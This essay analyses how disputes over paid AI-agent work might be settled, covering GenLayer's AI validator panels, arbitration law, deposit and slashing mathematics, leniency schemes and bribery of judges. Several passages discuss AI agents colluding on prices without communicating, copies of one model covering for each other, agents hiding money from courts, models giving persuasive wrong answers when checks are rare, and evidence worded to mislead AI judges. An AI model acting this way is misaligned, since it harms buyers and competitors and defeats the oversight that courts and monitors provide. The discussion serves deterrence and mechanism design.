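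The furniture maker and the data company would write part of their contract in plain English, and the validators could look things up on the web. If a dispute arose, one validator would act as leader, examine the evidence and propose a result, such as that 30 of the 200 entries were stale. The others would work through the case separately and submit encrypted votes so they could not copy each other. The leader would then reveal its work, the validators would reveal their votes, and a majority could accept the result. Without a majority, the case could pass to a new leader or end as undetermined.

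AI models rarely produce identical answers, so the contract's writer has to define what counts as agreement. The contract can require exactly the same figure for the number of rows, and have an AI model compare the counts of stale entries using criteria set in advance. If the leader counts 30 stale entries and another validator counts 27, these criteria determine whether they agree. A loose definition makes a majority easier to reach, but also makes that majority weaker evidence that the leader is right.

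Under GenLayer's *Appeals Process*, anyone can appeal for a period after the vote, including someone who has no part in the deal, but the appellant must post a bond. New validators decide whether to reopen the case, and if they do, a new leader judges it again. Each further appeal doubles the number of validators, until a majority agrees or every validator has taken part. The appellant receives a reward if the appeal succeeds and may lose the bond if it fails. The description gives no amounts, so a buyer cannot calculate whether an appeal is worthwhile, although it can under ADRP.

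GenLayer also gives two accounts of who hears an appeal. Its overview describes a new, larger group of validators, while its page on appeals says new validators join the original ones. The difference could change the outcome of a case. Suppose five validators vote four to one for the data company, and an appeal doubles the panel to ten. If the original five remain and none of them change their vote, all five newcomers must side with the furniture maker to overturn the result. If all ten validators are new, only six must do so.

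GenLayer slashes validators that miss the deadline for handling a case or an appeal. The listed grounds for slashing do not include a wrong vote, so a validator that approves a bad verdict on time would keep its stake. This kind of slashing also does not penalize the agent that caused the dispute. The contract could require the data company to post a deposit and let the verdict decide what happens to it, but the parties would have to arrange that themselves.

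When the period for appeals ends, the result becomes permanent and the contract can act on it. GenLayer's description of the process doesn't give the length of this period or the number of cases decided. In an undated post, GenLayer described itself as "nearing Mainnet", meaning the public version of its blockchain, on which tokens would have real value. In January it had announced a new test network, Bradbury.

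### Internet Court

Internet Court is GenLayer's attempt to make its judges part of a standard that other companies also use. The GenLayer Foundation leads the 27 companies behind the July launch, which include the crypto exchange OKX and the wallet provider MetaMask. The Sociable describes a collection of existing protocols that together cover a whole deal. One identifies the agents, others let them negotiate and pay, and GenLayer, Kleros and UMA handle disputes. Kleros is a token court, and UMA is another system for settling disputes on blockchains.

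The consortium calls this an open standard under open governance. Forbes Hrvatska's *AI agenti dobivaju vlastiti internetski sud* calls Internet Court the main application of GenLayer's blockchain. Both descriptions can be true, but a company that adopts the standard should know that its leading sponsor also supplies the judges.

Castellana traces the idea to StakeHound, a company he used to run, which lost $150 million when a custodian misplaced two digital keys. According to Unchained, the experience taught him how slow and expensive the legal system can be. He told Forbes Hrvatska that he was not trying to compete with the courts but wanted to offer an alternative for cases such as a $10,000 dispute, which would not justify hiring a lawyer. He said the system might settle such a dispute for a few cents, and according to the article, a verdict would take minutes.

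The verdict may take minutes, but it becomes final only after the period for appeals. What the validators charge also doesn't cover gathering the evidence, which for the supplier list meant checking 200 companies. The Sociable's report compares Internet Court with American civil cases, which it says take 344 days on average, but for most disputes as small as the furniture maker's, the realistic alternative is to write off the loss.

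There is little public evidence of use. Heurist's *internetcourt* (2026), a March listing in a catalogue of add-ons for AI agents, recorded four installations. It described agreements on Base Sepolia, a test network whose tokens have no real value. If both parties accept the outcome, the agreement settles at once. If they disagree, they submit evidence, and GenLayer's AI jury finds for one party or the other or returns "undetermined". The listing describes no way to split the money. If the work contained 170 good entries and 30 stale ones, a jury limited to these verdicts could not order the $60 refund that ADRP allows.

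The clearest example of use is Collective Memory, a social platform that pays people for real-time photos, videos and reports. Forbes Hrvatska reported that the platform uses GenLayer to assess disputed photographs. Judging whether a photo deserves a reward is quite different from settling disputes between buying and selling agents, which the companies launched Internet Court to do.

### Standard forms and standard terms

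Two other protocols leave the decision to somebody else. One of them, *Agentic Dispute Protocol* (Kotecha, 2025), defines standard messages with which software can file a claim, answer it, submit evidence and receive a ruling. Suppose a company rents access to a service that promises to respond within 200 milliseconds, and the service is slower. The company's agent files a claim for $5,000 with logs as evidence. The provider's agent then admits or denies each part of the claim and can file a counterclaim. If it does not respond, the dispute service may rule against the provider by default.

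Unlike ADRP, this protocol lets agents file claims themselves. That would be faster, but a badly configured agent could start a dispute that nobody at its company wanted. The judges may be humans, AI models or both, and they issue each ruling as data for software and as a PDF for people. Every step goes into a signed log. Kotecha also recommends publishing tests of whether the judges are biased, for example against small companies. The sample entries give each judge a "fairness score", with no formula for calculating it.

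Kotecha works for Consulate, which the draft describes as the first company to use the protocol. The draft expired on 17 April 2026. A court without a format of its own could still use the draft's, but the draft sets no fees or penalties, so it does not by itself make misconduct more expensive.

The American Arbitration Association's Legal Context Protocol, launched in June 2026, attaches a record of the legal terms to a deal between agents before any dispute exists. For the supplier list, this record could show which terms the two companies had accepted and where they had agreed to take a dispute. Someone would still have to decide whether the 30 stale entries breached those terms.

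According to Trinsic's *AAA and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce*, anyone may use and modify the software under an open licence, and control of the protocol is meant to pass to a neutral foundation. The AAA charges for running arbitrations, so it would benefit if many of the recorded terms named it. But a clear record of the terms would help under any of these systems, including ADRP, where missing or vague criteria are a main ground for disputes.

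### When a ruling is legally binding

An escrow program can pay out after a ruling whether or not a court would recognise the ruling. That may be enough for the furniture maker's $60. The ruling's legal status matters when the loser sues to get the money back, or when the winner is owed more than the escrow contains.

In the United States, a private ruling gets most of its legal force from the Federal Arbitration Act. If two companies agreed in writing to arbitrate, a court will normally hold them to it, unless there are grounds that would invalidate any contract, such as fraud. The winner can then ask a court to confirm the ruling, which makes it enforceable like a judgment. The loser cannot overturn it merely because the arbitrators got the facts wrong. The grounds for overturning a ruling are narrower and include corruption, clear bias, a refusal to hear important evidence, and a decision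 on something the parties never submitted.

ADRP has each principal sign a document before its agent starts trading, to meet the requirement of a written agreement. The document names the pool of judges, the governing law and the fees. In April, Stone claimed that this made the system enforceable without any new legislation. In the much more careful September version, Stone forbids users of ADRP from presenting it as a guarantee that a court will send a dispute to arbitration, and recommends a written legal opinion in each jurisdiction.

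An agent's involvement does not make the agreement invalid. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that most American states have adopted, provides that software on both sides can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. The agreement is easier to dispute if the agent exceeded its authority, or if a company's signed document covers some of its deals but not the one at issue. Stone's approach at least has the principal sign the agreement to arbitrate, rather than the agent.

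A bigger uncertainty is whether a panel of AI models can issue an award. Congress passed the Federal Arbitration Act in 1925 with human arbitrators in mind, and the text doesn't settle the question. ADRP also limits evidence to 20 files and 10 megabytes, so a losing company whose important evidence didn't fit could argue that the judges refused to hear it. If forfeited fees fund the judges, a buyer whose complaint they called frivolous could argue that they were biased. A court might reject these arguments, particularly if the parties had knowingly accepted the rules.

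GenLayer faces an additional difficulty because it presents its independence from any one jurisdiction as an advantage. Arbitration is usually tied to a jurisdiction whose courts can supervise it and hear challenges. ADRP's sample agreement names Delaware. A company that wanted a court to enforce a GenLayer verdict would have to show which country's arbitration law applied and that both sides had agreed to it. Even if a result is irreversible on the blockchain, the loser may still be free to sue for the same amount in an ordinary court.

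Kotecha offers a choice of legal methods. One is expert determination, in which the parties hire an expert to establish a technical fact and apply a formula from their contract. This would suit a claim that a service took longer than 200 milliseconds to respond. For disputes that need legal judgement, the draft relies on binding arbitration under the "Federal Dispute Act". No such statute appears to exist, and Kotecha presumably means the Federal Arbitration Act.

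A binding ruling can also leave the buyer worse off than no ruling. ADRP's judges cannot award more than the price. Suppose the furniture maker relied on the $400 list and wasted $5,000 on a mailing to companies that had closed. Under ADRP, it could recover at most its $400 and its filing fee. If it had agreed to arbitrate every claim arising from the deal, a court might refuse to hear its claim for the $5,000.

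## Theory: when penalties deter an agent or a group of agents

Under ADRP, a dishonest seller can lose little more than the price of the job. Whether that deters cheating depends on how much the seller gains by it and how likely a court is to punish it. The economist Gary Becker analysed human crime in this way in *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), where people considering an offence compare the gain with the penalty, weighted by the chance of receiving it.

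### How large a deposit has to be

Suppose a seller stakes a deposit S on each job, and a court that finds it guilty takes the whole deposit. An honest job earns a profit of m, and cheating earns an extra g. A seller that cheats loses its deposit with probability p, the penalty probability, which covers everything from someone noticing the misconduct to a court punishing it. An honest seller still loses its deposit with probability e, because courts sometimes impose false penalties. Average earnings per job are then:

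- for an honest seller, m − eS
- for a cheating seller, m + g − pS

Honesty pays at least as well as cheating if m − eS ≥ m + g − pS. Cancelling m and rearranging gives the smallest deposit that deters cheating:

S ≥ g/(p − e)

This only works if p is larger than e. A court that punishes honest sellers as often as cheats deters nobody, whatever the deposit.

Honest sellers must also find the market worth joining, which means that m − eS cannot fall below zero. The largest deposit they will accept is therefore:

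S ≤ m/e

Suppose the gain from cheating is $200, a cheater has a 25 percent chance of being penalized and the profit from honest work is $50. If the chance of a false penalty is 2 percent, the deposit must be at least $200/0.23, or about $870, and at most $50/0.02, or $2,500. Any amount in between works, although even at $870 false penalties cost an honest seller an average of $17.40 per job, about a third of its profit. If the chance of a false penalty is 10 percent, the minimum rises to $1,333 and the maximum falls to $500, so no deposit works. The two limits meet at 5 percent, where both are $1,000.

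In this example, a court has to punish cheats at least five times as often as it punishes honest sellers. If it can't, raising the deposit doesn't help, because a larger deposit raises the cost of being wrongly punished along with the cost of cheating.

The chance of a false penalty also depends on how often buyers complain. Suppose judges decide 80 percent of cases correctly, whether the job was good or bad. If buyers complain about 31 percent of bad jobs and 10 percent of good ones, the chance that a bad job is penalized (p) is about 25 percent, and the chance that a good job is penalized (e) is 2 percent. If buyers start complaining about half of all good jobs, e rises to 10 percent, even though the judges are as accurate as before. A filing fee that is too low can therefore ruin a market for honest sellers by encouraging complaints about good work.

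At the more favourable error rate, the data company's $100 deposit would deter only cheating worth up to $23. If the company also had to refund the $400, it would have $500 at risk, enough to deter cheating worth up to $115. A company that could save $200 by copying an old list would still profit from doing so. The deposit must also cover only one job at a time. A seller that accepts 20 jobs against a single $870 deposit and cheats on all of them gains $4,000 and loses at most $870.

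Becker's original model left out false penalties. *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence Theory and Experimental Evidence* credits Harris with adding them in 1970 and Png with modelling both kinds of error in 1986. In the standard theory, punishing an innocent person harms deterrence as much as letting a guilty one escape, because only the difference between p and e matters. Lowering p from 25 to 20 percent therefore raises the minimum deposit to $1,111, as does raising e from 2 to 7 percent. But false penalties do more damage when honest sellers are free to stay away, because the higher e also cuts the maximum deposit from $2,500 to $714, while the lower p leaves it unchanged. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in the published version of the same paper, show that the two errors also stop being equivalent if people are risk averse, meaning that they prefer a certain sum to a gamble with the same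 average. A seller with one job and one deposit has more reason to be risk averse than a company with thousands.

### Harsher penalties can mean fewer checks

So far we have treated p as fixed, but it depends on somebody telephoning 200 companies. Becker also counted the cost of enforcement. Fleury (2019), in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, explains that because fighting crime is expensive, the total loss to society is smallest when some crime remains.

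*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies Becker's reasoning to two AI models. One answers questions and can gain by giving a persuasive wrong answer. The other decides whether to pay for a check. When heavy penalties make wrong answers rare, most checks waste money, so the second model checks less and wrong answers become profitable again.

The two sides balance when checking neither gains nor loses money on average. At that point, the share of honest work is:

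(reward for a catch − cost of a check) / (reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm)

The penalty for cheating doesn't appear in this formula. Suppose a buyer recovers $60 by exposing a bad supplier list, spends $15 on checking it and loses another $15 if it complains about a good one. The share of honest lists is then 45/75, or 60 percent. Doubling the penalty would halve how often buyers check and leave the share at 60 percent. Cutting the cost of a check to $5 would raise the share to 73 percent. Real markets may not settle at this point. Agarwal and colleagues find that the balance is generally unstable, so they keep adjusting the rewards during training. The model still gives a digital court a reason to spend money on making checks cheaper before it raises deposits.

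### Penalties that grow with the number of offenders

Blockchains can punish groups more harshly than individuals, which is called correlated slashing. A validator that signs two conflicting versions of the ledger may have made an honest mistake, such as running one account on two badly coordinated computers, but a hundred validators doing it together may be attacking the network. The danger arises at about one third of all validators, because these networks treat a block as final once two thirds have approved it. Two conflicting blocks can both reach that level only if at least a third of the validators sign both.

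Under the rules introduced by Ethereum's Pectra upgrade in May 2025, an offender immediately loses 1/4096 of its deposit, or about 0.02 percent. Around 18 days later it loses a further share of the deposit, equal to three times the fraction of all staked money held by validators slashed within a period of about 36 days. If offenders hold 1 percent of the stake, each loses another 3 percent of its deposit, and if they hold a third, each loses all of it.

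Polkadot, another proof-of-stake network, squares the fraction. In the design that Cevallos describes in *Slashing mechanisms*, when k of n validators commit the offence, each offender loses (3k/n)² of its stake, up to 100 percent. The table applies both rules to a network of 300 validators with equal stakes and leaves out Ethereum's small immediate penalty.

| Offenders out of 300 | Ethereum's rule | Polkadot's rule |
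|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 50 | 50% | 25% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% |

Squaring is gentler on small groups, whose offences are more likely to be accidents. Even a 1 percent penalty matters, since Cevallos puts a validator's yearly return at 10 to 20 percent of its stake. Ethereum's calculation also includes offenders discovered after the validator in question, whereas Cevallos's rule doesn't raise earlier penalties. This gives a member of a guilty group a reason to report itself before the count goes up.

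Correlated slashing is risky for paid agent work because agents can fail together without colluding. Fifty unrelated companies might sell supplier lists compiled by the same AI model. If the model misreads a business register, all fifty deliver bad lists in the same week, and correlated slashing would penalize them as if they had colluded. Cevallos would reimburse validators after a confirmed software bug, but a court for agents would need someone who could distinguish a shared bug from collusion. The risk is greater in small markets. If two of six sellers made the same honest mistake, they would make up a third of the market and lose their entire deposits under either formula.

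### Larger groups leave more traces

Larger conspiracies are easier to discover. Suppose each member independently has a 5 percent chance of leaving proof of the scheme. The chance that a group of n members leaves no proof is 0.95^n, so a group of ten is exposed about 40 percent of the time and a group of fifty about 92 percent.

A court can require a much smaller deposit if proof left by any member of a group convicts all of them. If each cheat gains $200 and leaves proof 5 percent of the time, and the chance of a false penalty is 2 percent, deterring a lone cheat would take a deposit of $6,667, far above the $2,500 that honest sellers would accept. Deposits of about $525 each could deter ten conspirators, and about $221 each could deter fifty.

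But if a log incriminates only the member who kept it, everyone else's risk stays at 5 percent. The result for large groups holds only if records identify a member's partners or members inform on each other.

### Rewards for informers

Competition authorities encourage cartel members to confess early by offering leniency, which means immunity or a smaller fine. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes how this worked against a cartel of European truck manufacturers. In 2016 the European Commission fined the cartel €2.93 billion but spared MAN, which had revealed it, a fine of around €1.2 billion.

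A digital court could let the first agent that submits the group's logs keep its deposit and collect part of everyone else's. Suppose the five sellers who charge $400 for a supplier list that would cost $250 under competition each have a $2,000 deposit. If one informs and the court takes the other four deposits, a 10 percent reward comes to $800. A seller earns an extra $150 on every list while the group stays quiet, so one that expects at least six more sales does better by not informing, unless it fears that another member will inform first. Leniency works by creating that fear. Paying the informer all $8,000 would exceed the extra income from 53 sales, but it would also give agents a strong incentive to frame competitors.

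The side effects of rewards can leave no workable deposit. Suppose rewards raise the probability of a penalty from 25 to 35 percent, but false accusations raise the probability of a false penalty from 2 to 8 percent. The minimum deposit falls to $741 and the maximum falls to $625, so no deposit can satisfy both limits any more.

Cevallos limits the reward for reporting double signing to 10 percent of what a single offender would have lost, multiplied by the number of validators reported. The reward per validator doesn't rise with the size of the conspiracy, so reporters gain nothing by waiting for it to grow. Cevallos also caps the reward at the offender's own contribution to the stake, so that owners can't profit by reporting themselves. For example, a company might run a validator with a stake of $1 million, of which $10,000 is its own and the rest comes from outside backers. If it deliberately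 committed an offence that costs the whole stake and reported it through a second validator, a 10 percent reward would bring in $100,000. The cap reduces this to $10,000, the same amount the company loses. For serious offences without a short proof, anyone may request an investigation by posting a deposit as "bait". They lose the bait if the validators vote to reject the report and can earn up to ten times its value if the vote confirms it.

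Some schemes for breaking up a cartel don't need a confession. Idowu and colleagues describe a proposal by Banerjee in which a platform promises to compensate the first seller that cuts its price, provided the others retaliate by cutting theirs. In theory, every seller then rushes to cut its price first, prices fall to the competitive level at once, and the platform never has to pay. But sellers could abuse the promise by taking turns at colluding and defecting.

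Leniency is one of five groups of remedies that Idowu and colleagues try to transfer from human markets to AI agents.

| Remedy | Use among humans | Version for AI agents | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Fines; bans from public contracts | Lower scores, loss of tools, exclusion from a market | A banned agent returns as a slightly altered copy |
| Leniency and rewards | Immunity for the first cartel member to confess | Immunity or payment for the first agent to submit logs | False reports; agents unaware that they are colluding |
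| Monitoring | Statistical checks on bids and prices | Overseer agents that search messages and prices | Similar models behave alike without coordinating |
| Market design | Sealed bids | Hidden or delayed price data; agents built on different models | Less communication also hinders useful cooperation |
| Governance | Signed declarations that bids are independent | Separating those who run agents from those who set penalties | Too many interactions for humans to review |

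The table's evidence for sanctions includes a simulation in which a growing penalty on high prices drove collusion close to zero, but many of the other entries are suggestions.

### When group members do not behave like separate people

Leniency assumes that each conspirator puts its own interests first. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, use two imaginary twins, Anna and Betty, to show why this assumption matters. If the twins are indifferent to each other, punishing Anna for something Betty did will not deter Betty. If each is equally happy when either of them succeeds, Anna will confess to Betty's offences or hand over her own assets so that Betty can carry on. A court can deter such a pair only by punishing both.

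Copies of one AI model may resemble either version of the twins. If two copies want the same customer served and don't care which of them does it, neither gains anything by informing on the other. If each wants to serve the customer itself, they are competitors, and a reward for informing might work. A court can't tell which case it faces by checking whether the models are identical, because copies with different instructions can have conflicting goals.

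Copies also make the exposure calculation less reliable, because it assumed that members make mistakes independently. Fifty copies with the same instructions may all make the same mistake or all avoid it. In the extreme case, where their mistakes always coincide, the group leaves proof 5 percent of the time instead of 92 percent, and adding more copies doesn't raise that figure.

When agents coordinate without messages, an informer has little evidence to hand over. Idowu and colleagues point out that agents that learn to keep prices high without communicating may have no internal notion of collusion, and so nothing to confess. Banerjee's price rule might still help, since it rewards a visible price cut. To fine the five sellers, a court would have to know that the competitive price was $250, but the competitive price of a new kind of service may be unknown.

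If one owner poses as many sellers, a reward for betraying a partner only moves the owner's money from one identity to another. Extra identities can also dilute a correlated penalty. Under the squared formula, ten offenders out of 30 sellers would lose their whole deposits. If their owner first registered 270 idle sellers, the same ten out of 300 would lose only 1 percent. Polkadot avoids this because validators need backing to win one of a limited number of places, but a market that anyone can enter would have to measure the offenders' share by deposits instead of by number of identities. Tying every agent to its owner, as httpi would, helps only until someone rents other people's identities.

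### Agents that do not care about money

All these calculations assume that losing money matters to whoever decides to cheat. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) doubts that punishing an AI system is feasible and asks what punishment could mean for something without a body. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that developers may not want to build in sanctions that could cost them business, that humans may be unable to disable agents more capable than themselves, and that agents may have motives so unlike ours that threats don't deter them.

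Arbel and colleagues reply that a fine can deter an agent that feels no fear, as long as the agent pursues a goal and recognises that the fine would leave it with fewer resources to reach that goal, above all the computing power that httpi also aims to restrict. The argument is plausible for a long-running agent that plans ahead and knows the rules. It is much weaker for a helper that checks telephone numbers for ten minutes and then ceases to exist, because a later ruling cannot affect its task.

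Penalties can also work through training, even if the agent does no planning. Agarwal and colleagues say an agent has an incentive for a behaviour only if the training signal makes that behaviour more likely. On this view, a $100 fine that never reaches the training process will not change the model. The owner would have to feed the verdict back into training or replace the agent, and needs a reason to do so.

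*Superintelligence and Law* also considers designing agents to treat the law as binding in itself, so that they obey it even when nobody could punish them. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* divides responsibility for agents' obedience to the law among humans: developers could have a duty to build law-following agents, companies could be liable when agents they deploy break the law, and users could be forbidden to use illegal agents.

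### Owners who cannot pay, or who can easily afford to

Fining an agent's owner deters misconduct if the owner can influence the agent and has something to lose. Arbel and colleagues argue that owners often cannot foresee what their agents will do. They compare punishing only owners to holding Walmart liable for a murder committed by an employee, but not the employee. PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which several buyers' purchasing agents agree on a maximum price to pay suppliers. A company using one of these agents could face antitrust scrutiny and a separate dispute with its AI vendor over who should have prevented the agreement. A fine might still lead that company to choose and supervise its next agent more carefully.

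Some agents have an owner with no money, or no owner at all. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that an agent may keep running after its owner dies, or that shell companies may hide who controls it. It compares this to the problem of ships with distant owners, which maritime law solved by letting courts act against the ship itself. It also suggests a modern version of the Roman *peculium*, a fund that an owner set aside for a slave's business, which limited what the owner could lose. Under the modern version, an agent would need registered capital or insurance before it could trade.

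A deposit paid in advance gives an otherwise penniless owner something to lose, but it also keeps out honest newcomers. At $870 per job, a small company with 20 open jobs would have to lock up $17,400.

Rich owners may treat fines as a business expense. Even for them, cheating loses money on average if the penalty exceeds g/(p − e), where g is the gain from cheating, p is the chance that a cheat is penalized and e is the chance that an innocent seller is. A court that only orders refunds will usually fall short of that. Peter Salib, who co-wrote *How to Count AIs*, said in episode 44 of the podcast AXRP that damages can exceed the harm when offenders often escape detection. If only one cheat in four is penalized, the penalty for a $200 gain has to be at least $800, even if the court never punishes an innocent seller.

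A busy seller loses more income from a market ban than an idle one, so the penalty automatically scales with the size of the business. Suppose there is no deposit and the court permanently bans any seller it finds guilty. With a 2 percent chance of a false penalty on each job, an honest seller lasts 50 jobs on average and earns $2,500. A seller that cheats every time earns $250 per job but lasts only four jobs on average, so it earns $1,000. If the chance of a false penalty rises to 10 percent, the honest seller lasts ten jobs and earns $500, so cheating earns more. For sellers that plan to stay indefinitely, a ban therefore works under the same conditions as a deposit, and judging errors limit it just as much. A ban requires no money up front, but it does little to deter a seller that was about to leave anyway.

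A ban also fails if the seller can come back under a new name. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* compares this to a "phoenix company", which closes to escape its debts and reopens as a new business. It proposes making identities hard to replace and having the few companies that supply AI models check a register of banned agents before serving them. The register would put pressure on agents that rent their models, but an owner who runs a freely available model on their own computers wouldn't need those suppliers.

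### Letting AI systems hold property

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* cites an argument by Salib and Goldstein that AI systems can be deterred much as companies are if they own property, because without it they have nothing to lose. Arbel and colleagues build on this by proposing a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp. Humans would own it, AI systems would run it, and it could hold money and computing power, sign contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. Every official act would carry a digital signature identifying the corporation.

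The proposal is also meant to solve the problem of the twins. The AI system that controls the signature can share its powers with other systems, but the corporation pays for whatever they do, so the corporation has reason to give broad powers only to systems with the same goals and narrow powers to the rest. A corporation that chooses badly loses its money and eventually its computing power. Over time, Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving corporations to behave like single agents with consistent goals, so that a court could fine a corporation without knowing how many copies it contains. This is a prediction from economic theory, and it depends on the law stopping AI systems from getting resources elsewhere.

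A corporation can still do more damage than it can pay for. In the podcast, Filan suggested requiring an AI system to buy liability insurance from the company that made it, which would give that company a reason to make the system safe. Salib objected that a sole insurer could charge whatever it liked. He suggested that courts could instead deny AI systems bankruptcy and make them pay large judgments out of future earnings. This would work only if the systems kept earning money, and a model may soon lose its customers to a better one.

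The idea itself also faces strong opposition. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes legal personhood for AI agents as impractical, and the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning businesses run by algorithms because they would mostly be useful for crime. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal uses an AI system's drive to acquire resources as leverage, although researchers usually regard that drive as a danger. An agent that avoids fines to protect its money also has a reason to hide that money from a court.

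## Theory: keeping judges honest through bonds, audits and appeals

An owner who stands to lose a large deposit may find it cheaper to bribe the judges. Judges who refuse bribes may still vote without examining the evidence. In both cases the court misses more cheats and punishes more honest sellers. If these errors become common enough, no deposit can deter cheating. Paying judges more does not help by itself, because the court has no list of correct answers to check their votes against.

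### Paying judges to agree

Token courts compare the votes with each other instead. The idea comes from Buterin's *SchellingCoin* (2014), a proposal for feeding facts about the outside world into a blockchain without trusting any single source. It is named after the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed that people who cannot communicate often coordinate by choosing the answer that stands out. If they have all seen the same evidence, the true answer may be the one that stands out.

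Suppose five judges vote on whether the 30 stale entries breached the supplier list contract. Each judge who votes with the majority earns $10, and the others earn nothing. A judge who expects the rest to vote honestly earns $10 by doing the same and nothing by lying. Honest voting is then a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no judge gains by being the only one to change their vote.

Dishonest voting is also an equilibrium, because a judge who expects everyone else to lie earns the $10 by lying. Even without a conspiracy, the rule can reward the wrong vote. Suppose one judge telephones the 30 firms and concludes that the furniture maker is right, but thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the others will just read the data company's log and side with the seller. Voting for the seller earns this judge $7 on average, while voting for the furniture maker earns $3, so the money spent on the calls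 was wasted. Paying for agreement works best when the evidence is easy to check and clearly supports one side, as it does when the question is whether a file has 200 rows.

### The P + epsilon bribe

In January 2015, the computer scientist Andrew Miller came up with a way to bribe such a panel for free, which Buterin's *The P + epsilon Attack* (2015) describes. The data company would publish a smart contract with an unusual promise. Any judge who votes for the company receives $11 if the company loses the case, and nothing if it wins. A judge's earnings are then:

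| | Vote for the furniture maker | Vote for the data company |
|---|---|---|
| Most others vote for the furniture maker | $10 | $11 |
| Most others vote for the data company | $0 | $10 |

Voting for the data company pays more in both rows. If the judges care only about money, they all vote for the company, which wins and owes them nothing. They don't have to believe the bribe will work, because the company compensates them if it fails. At most two of the five judges can end up on the losing side, and each would be owed P (the normal reward of $10) plus epsilon (the small extra, here $1), so $22 locked in the contract is enough to back the promise.

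Encrypted votes like GenLayer's do not stop this bribe, because the contract can pay after the votes become public. The software is not an obstacle either, since *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) presents working smart contracts that offer bribes to Ethereum validators.

The bribe does cost something if enough judges refuse it on principle. Buterin points out that Bitcoin mining has the same theoretical weakness and has survived, perhaps because attackers cannot be sure that everyone is selfish. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, a post on the forum Ethereum Research, suggests that even the plain voting scheme may be somewhat resistant to attack, because the other party can offer a bribe too. If the furniture maker promises $11 to any judge who votes for it and loses, each judge earns most by being in the minority. The votes split, and one of the two companies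 has to pay. But this defence works only if an honest party notices the bribe in time and has the money for its own.

Paul Sztorc, who designed a similar voting system called Truthcoin, proposed that judges post large deposits and that those in the minority lose more of their deposit the closer the vote is, up to all of it in a nearly even split. With deposits of $500, the data company would have to promise each judge more than $510, and lock up over $1,020 to cover two of them. The deposits limit who can afford to make that promise, but the company still pays nothing if the bribe succeeds. They also make it riskier for an honest judge to disagree, since the judge who telephoned 30 firms could now lose $500 by voting for the furniture maker.

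Sztorc's scheme also makes private conspiracies harder, according to the Ethereum Foundation's *On Anti-Pre-Revelation Games* (2015). Judges may suspect that someone who suggests they all vote for the wrong side secretly plans to vote honestly and take a share of their deposits. But a smart contract that already holds the money removes much of that suspicion.

Buterin also considers having the judges cooperate against the briber. In a large panel, 51 percent could vote honestly so that the honest side wins, while the other 49 percent vote for the briber and collect the bribe. But each honest voter would earn more by joining the 49 percent. Once enough of them switch, the briber wins and pays nothing.

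### When a larger panel decides better

Judges make mistakes even when nobody bribes them, and a larger panel can reduce the number of wrong rulings. Under Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem, which GenLayer cites in support of its panels, the majority's accuracy approaches 100 percent as the panel grows if judges err independently and each is right more than half the time. If each judge is right less than half the time, a larger panel does worse.

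For five judges who are each right 70 percent of the time, the calculation is:

- exactly three right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 30.9%
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 36.0%
- all five right: 0.7⁵ = 16.8%

The majority is therefore right about 84 percent of the time, or about 92 percent with eleven judges. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* argues that AI makes large panels affordable, because models cost so much less than human arbitrators that a case could have dozens of models judging it. It compares such a panel to the popular courts of ancient Athens, where hundreds of citizens chosen by lot heard a case.

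Dozens of AI judges may run the same model, unlike the hundreds of jurors in an Athenian court, who each had their own mind. If the AI judges always give the same answer, a panel of any size is right 70 percent of the time, the same as a single judge. The table also includes a middle case, in which the judges all give the same answer in half of the disputes and decide independently in the rest.

| Judges | Independent, each right 70% | Same answer in half of disputes | Always the same answer | Independent, each right 40% |
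|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 74% | 70% | 35% |
| 5 | 84% | 77% | 70% | 32% |
| 11 | 92% | 81% | 70% | 25% |

In the middle case, even an infinitely large panel would be right only 85 percent of the time. Shared mistakes also make a unanimous vote less informative. Five independent judges are all wrong in about 0.25 percent of cases, while five copies of one model are all wrong in 30 percent.

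Wolters Kluwer's *The Predictive Path of Justice* cites research in which different models frequently reached opposite conclusions on the same legal case. This suggests that the models' judgments are somewhat independent, but it also raises doubts about their accuracy, because when two models give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one must be wrong.

Paying judges for agreement can make them less independent. An operator who wants to vote with the majority has a good reason to run the most popular model, since it is the best predictor of how the others will vote. GenLayer relies on its validators running different models, but a validator that chooses an unusual one risks being in the minority more often. A court could avoid this by assigning the models itself.

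The same problem affects the automatic checks in AgentCity. For valuable tasks, several agents do the same work and compare results. Ruan and Zhang estimate that an honest agent has a 50 percent chance of noticing a subtly falsified result. If one of three agents cheats, they calculate a 75 percent chance that at least one of the two honest agents notices. But if both honest agents run the same model and always notice or miss the same things, the chance is only 50 percent. If two of the three agents cheat together, the chance of catching them falls to zero, because they can outvote the third.

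When judges share a model, a cheat also has only one model to fool. The venture capital firm a16z crypto claims in *AI judges scale prediction markets* that manipulating a fixed AI model is harder than bribing the people who settle bets, because an attacker would have to corrupt the model's sources or its training data. But in a dispute over paid work, the parties supply much of the evidence themselves. If the data company words its log in a way that misleads one copy of the model, the same wording will probably mislead every copy.

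### Appeals as a price ladder

An appeal can correct a bad ruling, and it can also discipline the first panel if those judges are paid only when the second panel agrees with them. Buterin considers an endless series of such appeals as a defence against the free bribe, since a briber would have to corrupt every later panel as well. The weakness is that if the briber openly pays off one panel far in the future, the judges just before that panel have a reason to vote for the briber, and so do the judges before them, back to the first round. The sum the briber must have available is also finite, because money in the distant future is worth less today.

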